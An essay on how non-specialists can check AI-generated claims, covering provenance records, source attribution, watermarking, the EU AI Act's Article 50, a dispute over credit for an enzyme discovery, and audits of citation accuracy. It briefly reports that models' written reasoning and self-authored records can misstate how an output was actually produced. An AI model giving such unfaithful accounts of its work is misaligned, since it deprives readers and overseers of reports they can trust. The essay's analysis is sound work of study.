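# Provenance, transparency and the "many eyes" argument: how non-specialists can check knowledge produced by AI

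## What it takes for a non-specialist to check a claim made by AI

Large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from a very large body of writing, now write research papers, mathematical proofs and summaries of medical evidence. AI-generated knowledge means a claim, summary, proof or finding that comes wholly or mainly from such a system and that someone presents as true. Many people who depend on it are non-technical stakeholders, who must act on an AI-generated claim or answer for it but lack the training to check the system and, often, the claim itself.

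Suppose a local health official has to decide whether to fund a programme of home visits. In an AI-written summary passed on by a colleague, she reads that the programme cut hospital admissions by 30 per cent, with six citations for the figure. She is not an epidemiologist, and she did not see how the summary was produced.

She has to ask whether the claim is true, where it came from, and whether she can find out either with the training and time she has. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The figure could be right even if the system invented all six references, because a model can reproduce a number from its training data and attach made-up sources to it. Or the references could lead to a genuine evaluation that compared a hard winter with a mild one and attributed the difference to the programme. She would then know exactly where the claim came from, but it would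 still be false. The claim and the references could also all be in order without her being able to tell, because she cannot distinguish a sound comparison from a poor one.

A similar case reached an American court in August 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services had changed the conditions for its grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, and Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the changes while a lawsuit against them proceeds. According to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026), the grant documents cited seven articles, of which two appeared to be invented and three were missing from the journals named. The Croatian report *Nova sramota Kennedyjeva ministarstva*, from 24sata, adds that an expert witness had checked all seven and that the three missing articles were real but attributed to the wrong journals. It also reports that the judge did not find that the department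 had used AI, only that the citations looked AI-generated. Sorting out seven references took a lawsuit and an expert's testimony, neither of which is available to most readers of such documents.

### Words for different parts of the problem

Writers on the subject often use the names of the possible remedies interchangeably, although they bear on different parts of the official's problem.

Provenance is the record of a claim's sources, the steps that produced it, and who or what carried them out. For the official's summary, a good record would list the documents the system retrieved, the version of the system, the instruction someone typed in, and any changes a person made afterwards. Source attribution is narrower. It links a particular statement to the passage or data said to support it, for instance through a citation next to "30 per cent" that opens at the right row of the right table.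 Both help establish whether a claim is true only if somebody follows them back to the sources and can judge what is there.

Transparency means making information about a system or its output available to people outside the process that produced it. A developer might keep a full log of how the summary was produced but show it to nobody, which would be provenance without transparency. It might also publish a great deal about the system in general but have no record of this summary. Even when information is available, people may not be able to use it. If the developer sent the official several thousand lines of log, it would have been transparent with her, but she would be no better able to check the summary.

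Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its output, and also the name for the methods of finding out. A provenance record could establish that the system retrieved six papers before it wrote anything, but explaining why it then produced "30 per cent" and not "12 per cent" would require interpretability methods. The official could ask the system and get a fluent, plausible answer, but that answer might not be faithful, meaning that it might not reflect what actually produced the output. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, warn that the step-by-step reasoning that current models write out can be a plausible justification for a conclusion that was already fixed. Even a faithful account would explain the model's behaviour without answering the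 official's question, which is about hospital admissions.

External scrutiny is the examination of an AI system by people who do not work for its developer. It can help a non-specialist because others examine what she cannot. One reason to favour it is the many-eyes argument, according to which errors are more likely to be found and fixed when more reviewers can look. But outsiders mostly test a system on a sample of tasks, which is unlikely to have included the particular AI summary she wants to check.

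### Depending on people one cannot check

On its own, the official's inability to check the claim is hardly new, because people believe most of what they believe on the word of others. The philosopher John Hardwig named this condition and gave its best-known defence in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He imagined a layman who has not carried out the inquiry behind a claim, lacks the competence to do so and might never acquire it, cannot assess the expert's evidence, and may not even understand it. Hardwig thought that this layman could still believe the claim rationally if he has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe it.

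B's reasons in this formula are about A. They add nothing to the case for p, so a chain of people vouching for one another has to end with someone who holds the evidence. B also needs grounds for a fairly specific belief, that A has conducted the inquiry the question requires. Hardwig deliberately defined an expert by sustained inquiry, not by being right, because often nobody can tell who is right.

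Experts are in the same position as laymen for most of what they use. Hardwig gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom, he wrote, would not know how a given number in it was produced. He also wrote that most footnotes citing references are appeals to authority. On that view, even if all six citations in the official's summary are genuine, she would be relying on the word of six more groups of strangers.

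A layman gets good reasons to trust an expert mostly by asking other experts, which, as Hardwig admitted, lengthens the chain of dependence without ending it. He may also refuse to defer if he finds that the expert has a stake in the outcome or is acting in bad faith. When the best experts disagree and he cannot rank them, Hardwig advised him to suspend belief or admit that his choice has no rational basis. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, later gave a fuller list of evidence a novice can use: how rival experts argue against each other, how many others agree with each, what third parties think of them (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. All of these take some skill to interpret, but they are what people have, and the official's summary comes with few of them.

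Credentials are the most obvious gap, because a language model holds no licence that a professional body could withdraw. Worse, AI-written text can come with somebody else's credentials. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, described a Deloitte healthcare report for a Canadian province that cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. A reader who looked up the researchers would have found that they held university posts and been wrongly reassured.

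Institutions are harder to assess, and philosophers disagree about them. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, described what usually makes it acceptable for scientists to depend on one another. Training and peer review control this dependence, and researchers document their work so that others can check it if necessary. These controls never remove the need for trust, which Koskinen distinguished from reliance. Trust can be betrayed, so it is possible only towards someone who can take responsibility, whereas reliance can only be disappointed. (Studies of people using AI define trust as a person's attitude towards a system, usually measured by questionnaire, and reliance as whether the person accepts, edits or rejects its output.) Scientists also depend on instruments they do not understand, which is acceptable on the view Koskinen reconstructed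 as long as some trustworthy person understands the instrument and answers for it. Nobody can do this for many AI applications, because they reach their results by processes too fast and complex for anyone to grasp in full.

*Of opaque oracles*, a reply in the journal *Synthese*, argues that people can rely on an AI system without understanding its inner workings. Its example is AlphaFold2, an opaque system that predicts the shapes of proteins. According to the reply, what matters is whether tests have established that the system is reliable for the use in question, and whether the researchers who ran those tests deserve trust. This seems right about AlphaFold2, which does one well-defined thing, but it is less help to an official checking an AI-written summary. Someone would have to have tested the system on similar summaries, and the official would have to know about those tests. Even then,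 *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a particular instance. A further practical difficulty is that governments built their review procedures on the assumption that humans had produced the knowledge under review, as George (2026) observed in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*.

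A track record is the only traditional support for trust that an AI system can have in full. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argued that some systems qualify as epistemic authorities because of their track records. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) accepts such authority as legitimate where people understand well enough what a tool can and cannot do for the task. But the record has to be for the task in question. Success at reading X-rays would give the official no reason to trust the summary on her desk.

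The official could also consult a rival expert by putting the same question to a second AI system. Agreement between the two would count for much less if their answers shared an origin, and she would have no easy way to find out whether they did. Marchal and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the second answer would be independent. Systems trained on overlapping data towards similar objectives may converge on the same ways of framing a problem and weighing evidence. In future, AI agents could also fill the public record with material that appears to come from several independent sources but does not.

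She also loses some ordinary warning signs. A human expert who doesn't know a subject well may hesitate or contradict himself under questioning. Chatbots often attach caveats to their answers, so Lange went too far in holding that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt. But a caveat helps only if it appears where the answer is weak, and Marchal and colleagues describe current models' ability to be honest and truthful as limited and brittle.

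Lange advised treating a good system's output as one weighty reason among others, and not deferring to it in four situations: when the question lies outside the area for which people have validated the system, when there is evidence of bias or recurring error, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, and when the user has reasons of her own that the system probably did not consider. The official can recognize the last situation herself. She may know, for example, that the hospital closed a ward in the year of the evaluation, which would cut admissions with or without home visits. She needs someone else to tell her whether any of the other three applies.

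### Cheap to write, expensive to check

A long, competent-looking report used to be some evidence that a person had done the work, which is just what Hardwig's layman needs to know. Goldman's list does not include this kind of evidence. Ma (2026) argued in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that producing a plausible paper once took expertise, data and months of labour, so the effort required worked as a rough filter before any reviewer saw the text. AI has removed much of that effort without making checking correspondingly easier. Peer review, citation and journal prestige all relied on the old balance between the effort of writing and the effort of checking, Ma argued, so they now separate good work from bad much less reliably, even if every reviewer is as careful as before. This is a position paper, and its case rests on reasoning and other people's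 measurements.

According to Ma, the reader has to identify the central claims, find the evidence offered for each, recover the assumptions (including unstated ones), test whether the evidence supports the claims, judge whether the methods suit the question, and keep track of the limitations. The official would need perhaps half an hour to look up whether six papers exist. Reading them to see whether any reports a fall of 30 per cent might take a day or two, and deciding whether the programme caused the fall requires an epidemiologist. If forty authorities receive the same summary, which the system wrote once, forty officials each have to do this work.

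Filtering works only while the number of texts that arrive in a year, multiplied by the hours it takes to check one properly, stays below the total hours available from people able to check them. AI greatly increases the number of texts, but so far it has reduced the time needed to check each one much less.

Ma gave two answers to the obvious objection that AI will lower *c* as well. The first is that paper mills and careless authors can go on using poor systems however good the best ones become, since institutions reward text that looks plausible. This is convincing. The second is that a better generator lets one person produce many more texts, while a better checker still has to work through them one at a time. This is weaker, because people could in principle run many automated checkers at once, and Ma's evidence that these perform poorly covers only particular systems at a particular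 date. Checking can already be easy in mathematics, where a computer can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, a formal language and program, but Ma conceded that research in general has no such test. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, raised a different worry about automated tools for assessing research. Scientists often take markers of credibility out of the setting in which they meant something and use them for other purposes, and Lee thought that AI evaluation tools especially invite this. For example, readers can easily take a green tick as a sign that a claim is sound when it only confirms that the six papers cited exist.

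Ma proposed that authors record the structure of their argument once, as a graph linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that every later reader has less to reconstruct. As Ma said, it is still a hypothesis that this saves readers any work.

Proposals for helping people in the official's position tend to rest on one or more of three claims: that validating AI output requires a clear record of its origin, that people adopt systems and use them well when they are usable and understandable, and that letting more people examine output and systems catches more errors. All three can be tested, though some of the evidence comes from software, peer review and crowds, where the authors and reviewers were human.

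## Provenance: what the record contains and whether validation needs it

Todd Carpenter directs the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), which writes technical standards for publishers and libraries. In NISO's *For AI Systems, Provenance Is Fundamental to Building Knowledge, Trust, and Assessment* (2026), he argued that people need provenance and attribution to verify what generative AI systems produce. His example was Einstein's formula E = mc². He wrote that without a reference to the source, nobody can verify that Einstein put it forward first. That is right, but it concerns who deserves the credit. A physicist can test whether the formula is true without knowing who wrote it down first.

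Validation may not need provenance. Whether it does depends partly on what the record contains, because people use the word "provenance" for several different things.

### Four kinds of record

**Source attribution** lets the health official check whether the cited row of a table contains "30 per cent", and she may notice a mismatch, such as a row that covers only patients over 75. But she cannot tell from the citation whether the table is right, or whether the system took the figure from it. A system can write a sentence from its training and find a paper to cite afterwards, and the citation would look the same.

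Whether an AI system can record its sources depends on its design. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program first searches a collection of documents and passes the best matches to the model along with the question, so it can keep a list of what it passed on. Carpenter wrote that such systems can retain information about their sources, but that a base model is too complex and probabilistic to attribute specific facts. Retrieval systems can still cite the wrong document, and researchers have measured how often this happens.

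**Derivation** covers everything that went into the claim: the data, the code, the instruction someone typed and the intermediate steps. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for such records, called PROV, in 2013. In PROV, an *entity* is a thing, such as a dataset, a document or a single number. An *activity* is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. A small record for the official's figure, in PROV's own notation but without the opening lines that such a file needs, could look like this:

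```
entity(winter_before, [prov:label="Admissions, winter 2023-24"])
entity(winter_after,  [prov:label="Admissions, winter 2024-25"])
entity(evaluation,    [prov:label="Evaluation of home visits, table 3"])
entity(instruction,   [prov:label="Summarise the evidence on home visits"])
entity(figure,        [prov:value="30 per cent"])
activity(writing, 2026-09-14T10:02:00, 2026-09-14T10:03:00)
agent(model,     [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent', prov:label="name and version"])
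agent(colleague, [prov:type='prov:Person'])

wasDerivedFrom(evaluation, winter_before)
wasDerivedFrom(evaluation, winter_after)
used(writing, instruction, -)
used(writing, evaluation, -)
wasGeneratedBy(figure, writing, 2026-09-14T10:03:00)
wasDerivedFrom(figure, evaluation)
wasAssociatedWith(writing, model, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(model, colleague)
```

According to the record, a colleague asked a particular version of a model to summarise the evidence on home visits. The model received an evaluation that compared admissions in two winters, and a minute later it produced the figure. The hyphens mark details the record omits.

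The line `wasDerivedFrom(figure, evaluation)` needs the most care. Software can automatically log that the model received the evaluation and then wrote "30 per cent", but the figure may not have come from the evaluation, because the model might have ignored the document and reproduced a number from its training data. For this reason, PROV treats derivation as a separate statement, which nobody may infer merely because an activity used one thing and generated another. A programmer can read an ordinary program's code to see which input produced which output, but with a language model the derivation line is somebody's judgement, often based only on finding the same number in both places.

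A good derivation record lets another person repeat the steps or find the one she doubts, but it cannot establish that they were the right steps.

**Training-data tracing** follows an answer further back, to the texts the model learned from. For example, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, built *OLMoTrace*. It takes an answer from one of the institute's models, finds long, distinctive passages that also occur word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. This is possible because the institute publishes its training data, which most leading developers do not. If the official's summary had come from such a model, she might learn that "cut hospital admissions by 30 per cent" occurs in dozens of documents, perhaps about different programmes. OLMoTrace's developers warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of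 the answer or as evidence for it.

Influence functions are an attempt to get at the cause. They estimate how the model's output would change if a given training text had counted for slightly more. Write *θ* for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, *f* for the log-probability that the model writes "30 per cent" in answer to the official's question, and *L(z, θ)* for the model's error on a training text *z*. If *z* counts for more by a small amount *ε*, then *f* changes at the rate

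$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

The first factor measures how sensitive the answer is to a shift in each parameter, and the last gives the direction in which training on the text moves the parameters. *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error, corrects for differences in how much each shift raises the model's error on its other training texts. A large positive result means that the text made the answer more likely. Nobody can compute *H* exactly for a large model, so researchers approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) did so for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

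A text can influence a model's answer without supporting it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared a method related to influence functions with an ordinary keyword search. The keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while the influence method was better at finding the texts that moved the model towards its answer. Someone who wants evidence for the 30 per cent would therefore do better with the keyword search. Influence is the right measure for explaining why the model wrote that figure, but a widely copied mistake could also have a lot of influence.

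**Origin marking** attaches information about a file's origin to the file itself. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which brought together an Adobe initiative and a project of the BBC, Microsoft and other organisations. The Royal Society's *Generative AI, content provenance and a public service internet*, a note on a September 2022 workshop, describes how it works. The publisher or the editing software attaches a manifest, a set of statements about who made the file and what edits they made. It also computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the whole cryptographically. Anyone can then check who signed the statements and whether the file or the manifest has changed since. C2PA does not claim to verify whether an image is truthful, and workshop participants pointed out that someone could get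 around the system by photographing a photograph.

Signed metadata is little use for text, because people copy and paste text without it. A watermark is a pattern in the words themselves. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme in which the program uses the preceding word to divide the vocabulary pseudo-randomly into favoured and unfavoured lists, then makes the model more likely to choose favoured words. A detector that can reconstruct the lists counts how many favoured words a text contains. If half the vocabulary is favoured each time, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above that, which would almost never happen by chance.

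Watermarking works on long passages where the model had a choice of words. It cannot work on "30 per cent" because the phrase is too short and leaves no room for synonyms. If the official's colleague copies only the figure into a budget paper, the watermark is lost. Thorough rewording weakens the watermark in longer texts too. The absence of a watermark does not show that a person wrote the text, since it may have come from a system that does not add one.

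Experts nevertheless prefer this approach to detecting unmarked AI content. *The Verification Crisis* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) surveyed 21 researchers, policymakers and other disinformation specialists, who rated the effectiveness of detection tools at about 3.4 out of 7 and favoured provenance standards. The group was small and mostly European, and the survey was about deception, where knowing that a video did not come from the BBC can help a good deal. The official's summary is a different case, because nobody has lied to her about where it came from.

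### Article 50 and what a mark of origin can tell a reader

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide systems generating synthetic audio, images, video or text to put a machine-readable mark on the output and make the output detectable as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. Systems that only assist with standard editing, or that do not substantially alter what the user put in, are exempt.

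Organisations that use such systems must themselves disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose that AI produced any text they publish to inform the public on a matter of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July, gives providers until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August.

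If the official works in an EU country, the file her colleague forwarded may soon contain a mark that software can read. The duty to disclose would probably not apply to an internal summary. If her agency published the summary, it could apparently omit the disclosure once an editor had reviewed the text and the agency had taken responsibility for it, even if the editor could not check the 30 per cent.

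Even if the reader sees the mark, she can't tell from it whether a summary is correct. A system that marks its output marks correct and invented summaries alike, and a false summary by a human author would have no mark. At most, the mark could help her decide what to check first. If she knew that AI systems got one figure in ten wrong and human authors one in thirty, she would have a reason to start with the marked figures, but she still wouldn't know which of them were wrong.

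Participants in the Royal Society workshop worried that if a label used a word such as "verified", readers would think the content was trustworthy, when the label described only its origin. Readers who treat such labels as marks of truth may also start to distrust accurate content that lacks one, for instance because someone recorded it on an old device.

### The argument that validation needs provenance

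Marks of origin are the weakest case for Carpenter's claim. A better case uses records of sources and derivation, and it goes like this:

1. A reader who cannot test a claim directly must judge it by what stands behind it.
2. What stands behind an AI-generated claim is its sources, the steps that led from them to the claim, and any checks that someone carried out.
3. Without a record of these, supported and unsupported claims read alike.

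So a reader who cannot test an AI-generated claim needs such a record to validate it. Not all validation needs provenance, though, because some claims are easy to test. If an AI system states that 8,051 = 83 × 97, anyone can check by multiplying the two numbers. It doesn't matter whether the system worked out the factors, looked them up or guessed. The same is true of much harder mathematics when the proof is written in Lean, because a computer can check it.

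A defender of the argument can accept all this, since the first premise is about readers who cannot test the claim. The example shows that the need for provenance depends on the kind of claim. Results that are hard to find but easy to check do not need it. The official's figure is hard to check because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the home visits, which nobody can observe.

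Other people could still run a new test of the programme, for example by offering visits to randomly chosen households and comparing admissions. If they also found a fall of 30 per cent, it would hardly matter where the first figure came from. But the official would then depend on the new trial, so instead of the record behind the original claim she would need a record of who ran the trial and how.

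The second premise is harder to defend for weather forecasting. Few people who use a forecast know anything about the atmospheric models behind it, and a log of the computation would not help them. They rely on experience, because when a good forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about seven times in ten. A track record of outcomes can therefore substitute for a record of how each forecast was produced.

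It can do so because forecasts are numerous and all of the same kind, and everyone can see by the next day whether they were right. An AI system that summarises evidence on social programmes makes claims that may never visibly turn out right or wrong. Even with a track record, the reader has to know that the forecast she is reading came from the forecaster with that record. For AI systems this includes the version, since a developer can replace the model behind a product while keeping the product's name. So a track record can replace the details of how a system reached an answer, but the reader still needs the minimal provenance that connects the answer to the system. The second premise should therefore include track records among the things that can support a claim.

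An accountable person can play a similar role. If an epidemiologist whom the official has good reason to trust has checked the summary and answers for it, the official need not look at the record herself, though the epidemiologist needed it. Hardwig's chain of people vouching for one another ends in this way with someone who holds the evidence. The argument therefore requires only that somebody competent be able to use the record, who need not be the person relying on the claim.

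The third premise is roughly true for non-specialists but too strong. A claim can look wrong on its face, and the official may know enough about her own hospitals to find a fall of 30 per cent unlikely. More seriously, supported and unsupported claims may also read alike *with* a record. The grant documents that Judge Cooper considered had citations, some of them apparently invented, and these looked like the rest until an expert witness checked them. A record separates good claims from bad only when someone follows it. It is still useful, because without the citations the witness would have had nothing to follow and could not have shown that anything was missing.

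### True records of false claims, and the reverse

Every line of the PROV record above could be true even if the programme had no effect, since the milder second winter might explain the fall in admissions. Provenance therefore doesn't guarantee truth, but the argument is only that validation needs a record, not that a record is enough. The example supports that argument, because an epidemiologist who sees that the evaluation derives from two winters would immediately ask what those winters were like. She could not know to ask this if she had only the sentence "the programme cut admissions by 30 per cent".

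A correct result sometimes comes with a false account of its origin, as when a correct figure has an invented reference or a company overstates how much of a discovery its AI made by itself. The reader then loses her reason for believing the result. If the citation was the official's only evidence, she knows no more than she did before she read the summary, and she should look for other evidence without concluding that the programme failed.

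The AI system that produced a result may also write the record of how it did so, and that record may not describe the steps it actually took. Requiring a record could then just give readers a second unverified text.

The reply is that records are made in different ways. A program outside the model can log each document that the model retrieves, with the time and a hash of the contents, and the model's later account of itself does not affect that log. PROV can represent this difference because it allows a set of provenance statements, called a bundle, to be an entity with its own record of who or what produced it and when. A careful reader would give little weight to a bundle that the model wrote about its own work and more to one that the surrounding software created as events happened.

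This reply works for retrieval, code and file changes, but not for how the model derived the figure from the document, because ordinary logs don't record what happens inside the model. A reader can avoid this problem only by checking that the document supports the figure. Logs can also be incomplete, and the company that runs the system usually controls them. A signed log can still have been wrong from the start, because a signature only rules out later changes. At some point a person has to inspect the log or repeat some of the steps, and the official has to trust that person.

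With these qualifications, the argument holds for claims like the official's, which she cannot check directly and for which the system has no relevant track record. It supports providing a record of the sources and how the claim was derived from them, in a form that a competent person can follow. It does not show that a "made with AI" label or a list of influential training texts would serve the same purpose.

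### The enzyme dispute: credit and validity

A dispute in biology in September 2026 shows how separate the question of where a finding came from can be from the question of whether it is true. On 23 September the AI company Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model Claude had found an unknown enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 software agents running on Claude searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for a closer look.

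In jumbo phages, which are very large viruses that infect bacteria, one agent found a long series of repeated DNA sequences beside a reverse transcriptase gene and a second gene of unknown function. Anthropic named the combination array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 article in the *Journal of Virology* that had already described the enzyme in one such phage, along with a neighbouring non-coding region. Anthropic's claimed contribution was recognising the repeats and connecting them with both genes.

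Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years and called them "jumbotrons". *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His group had not published its findings, but it had used Claude for years and had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the jumbotrons with it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he and others had known about this work for years.

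Anthropic replied that it was not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system, that Claude was not trained on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Much of this is compatible with Mestre's account that his group knew of the system first, since the group could have known of it before anyone published it.

They disagree about whether Claude reached the result by itself. Mestre told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work and was not claiming that it did so deliberately. He said information about his research might have entered the model's training, but he thought it more plausible that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. NDTV's *Did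 AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* also notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his unpublished work.

A biologist can check whether the repeats are there by examining the viral DNA, regardless of who found them first or how. Mestre does not dispute the finding and calls his own "essentially the same". What the system does is still unknown, and only laboratory work can show it, however Mestre's complaint is resolved. Anthropic has not established a function, its preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results do not demonstrate gene editing.

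The question of credit, by contrast, is entirely about provenance, and its different parts would need different records. Mestre's dated drafts and messages can support his claim to have known of the system earlier. The New York Times, which first published the report in The Irish Times, reviewed some of them. In the Anthropic preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues rely on transcripts of the agents' sessions to establish what the agents did. They write that Claude recognised the repeats by reading the DNA directly, and they trace this to internal signals in the model that respond to repeated DNA.

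If the transcripts are complete, they are good evidence of what happened during those 21 hours, including what the agents received from the scientists. They cannot show what the model had already learned in training. The internal signals are some evidence that Claude noticed the pattern rather than remembered it, but a model that had read about jumbotrons might also notice the repeats and be more likely to think them important. Ruling that out would require searching the training data for Mestre's material, which outsiders cannot do. They have to rely on Anthropic's statement that it did not train Claude on user transcripts.

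The origin of the finding affects its credibility in one respect. If two groups found the same system independently, each finding supports the other. If Claude had picked up the idea from Mestre's drafts, Anthropic's report would add less, because his idea would have guided the agents' search. Even on Anthropic's account, the findings are not fully independent, because both groups used data from the same 2022 experiment, which recorded the RNA that jumbo phages produce during infection. An error in that data would mislead both groups.

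## How often citations and records in AI-written text hold up

The case for provenance depends on the records being mostly right. Researchers have audited the citations in AI-written text to measure how often they are correct.

### Recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined the two standard measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Suppose an AI-written answer contains 10 statements and 12 citations. If the citations fully support 6 of the statements, recall is 6/10, or 60 per cent. If 9 of the citations support their statements, precision is 9/12, or 75 per cent.

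A statement without a citation lowers recall but leaves precision unchanged. A system that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. Sources that each support only part of a sentence count towards precision if together they support all of it. Liu and colleagues gave the example of a sentence claiming that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one source for each half. Both sources count, but the first would not if the second were missing.

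In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that write their own answers (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) and had people judge the results. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of the sentences that needed support (recall), and 74.5 per cent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Citations tended to be less accurate where the judges found the answers more helpful. Liu and colleagues suspected that systems which copied closely from their sources cited them accurately but often copied material that did not answer the question. The products have changed a great deal since then, so these figures are out of date.

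### Newer audits of research agents and news assistants

Many AI systems now search the web dozens of times for one question and write a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 models on this task with 130 research questions. For each citation, their software checked whether the link worked, whether the page was about the same topic as the statement citing it, and whether it supported the facts in that statement.

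At least 94 per cent of the links from the eleven OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models worked, and at least 80 per cent of the pages were on topic. But the pages supported the facts in only 39 per cent of cases for the weakest of these models, GPT-5 Mini, and 77 per cent for the best, Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the others scored between 45 and 60 per cent. A reader who clicks on a link and skims the page would therefore usually be reassured, even though the page often doesn't support the fact.

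The researchers used another language model to grade the second and third tests, after calibrating it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts on facts. A statement failed if the page contradicted it, did not mention it, or left it uncertain, so a failed statement may still be true.

Other audits have produced much higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test called DRBench, in which the share of accurate citations ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. It also cites DRACO, a test in which the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from DRBench, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The audits also tested different systems and used different rules for what counts as support,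 and a figure for citation accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the rule used.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. With 2 uses, the cited pages supported about 80 per cent of the statements for both models. With 150, the share fell to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.4, although the links worked and the pages were on topic almost as often as before. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they combine too many pages. The method could also explain part of the decline, because the software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If more searching leads to longer passages between citations, more sentences will fail the check. Either way, a report that draws on more sources is not necessarily better supported.

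Some of these systems divide up the work in a way that can introduce further errors. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines a system in which one agent makes a plan, several others each write a one-page research note, and a writer combines the notes into a report. Each note has its own numbered list of references, so source 3 in one note is a different document from source 3 in the next. The writer may work from a note's paraphrase of a source and may also cite the wrong reference for it.

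Some audits check only whether the cited works exist, so they miss most of these faults. *BizSage* (2026) compared its developers' own research system with rivals, checking twenty outputs from each. It found no invented references among BizSage's 894, five from InternAgent-1.5 and two from another system. However, about 40 per cent of InternAgent's real references came from unrelated fields.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest audit of AI answers about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to the EBU, 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31 per cent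 of answers. Major problems of accuracy appeared in 20 per cent. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, with a rate of 72 per cent compared with less than 25 per cent for each of the others, according to the full report.

Answers to questions about BBC news had improved somewhat. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that 51 per cent had significant problems in an earlier BBC study, against 37 per cent in the EBU's. The German broadcaster DW reported that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In January 2026 the Polish readership researchers Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa presented a replication with similar results (Markowska, 2026, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*).

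The start-up Forum AI published an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, Forum AI asked the chatbots more than 3,100 questions and found factual errors in nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections. It also reported in May that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors. That finding would be important if true, but Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers.

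*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checker Full Fact, tested whether chatbots' answers stay the same. Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The chatbots usually answered correctly, but several gave different years on different days for England's last major football trophy, sometimes 2025 and sometimes 2022. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. A test on a single day would have missed this variation, which is a reason to include the date of an answer in its provenance record along with the model version.

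### Real numbers in the wrong place

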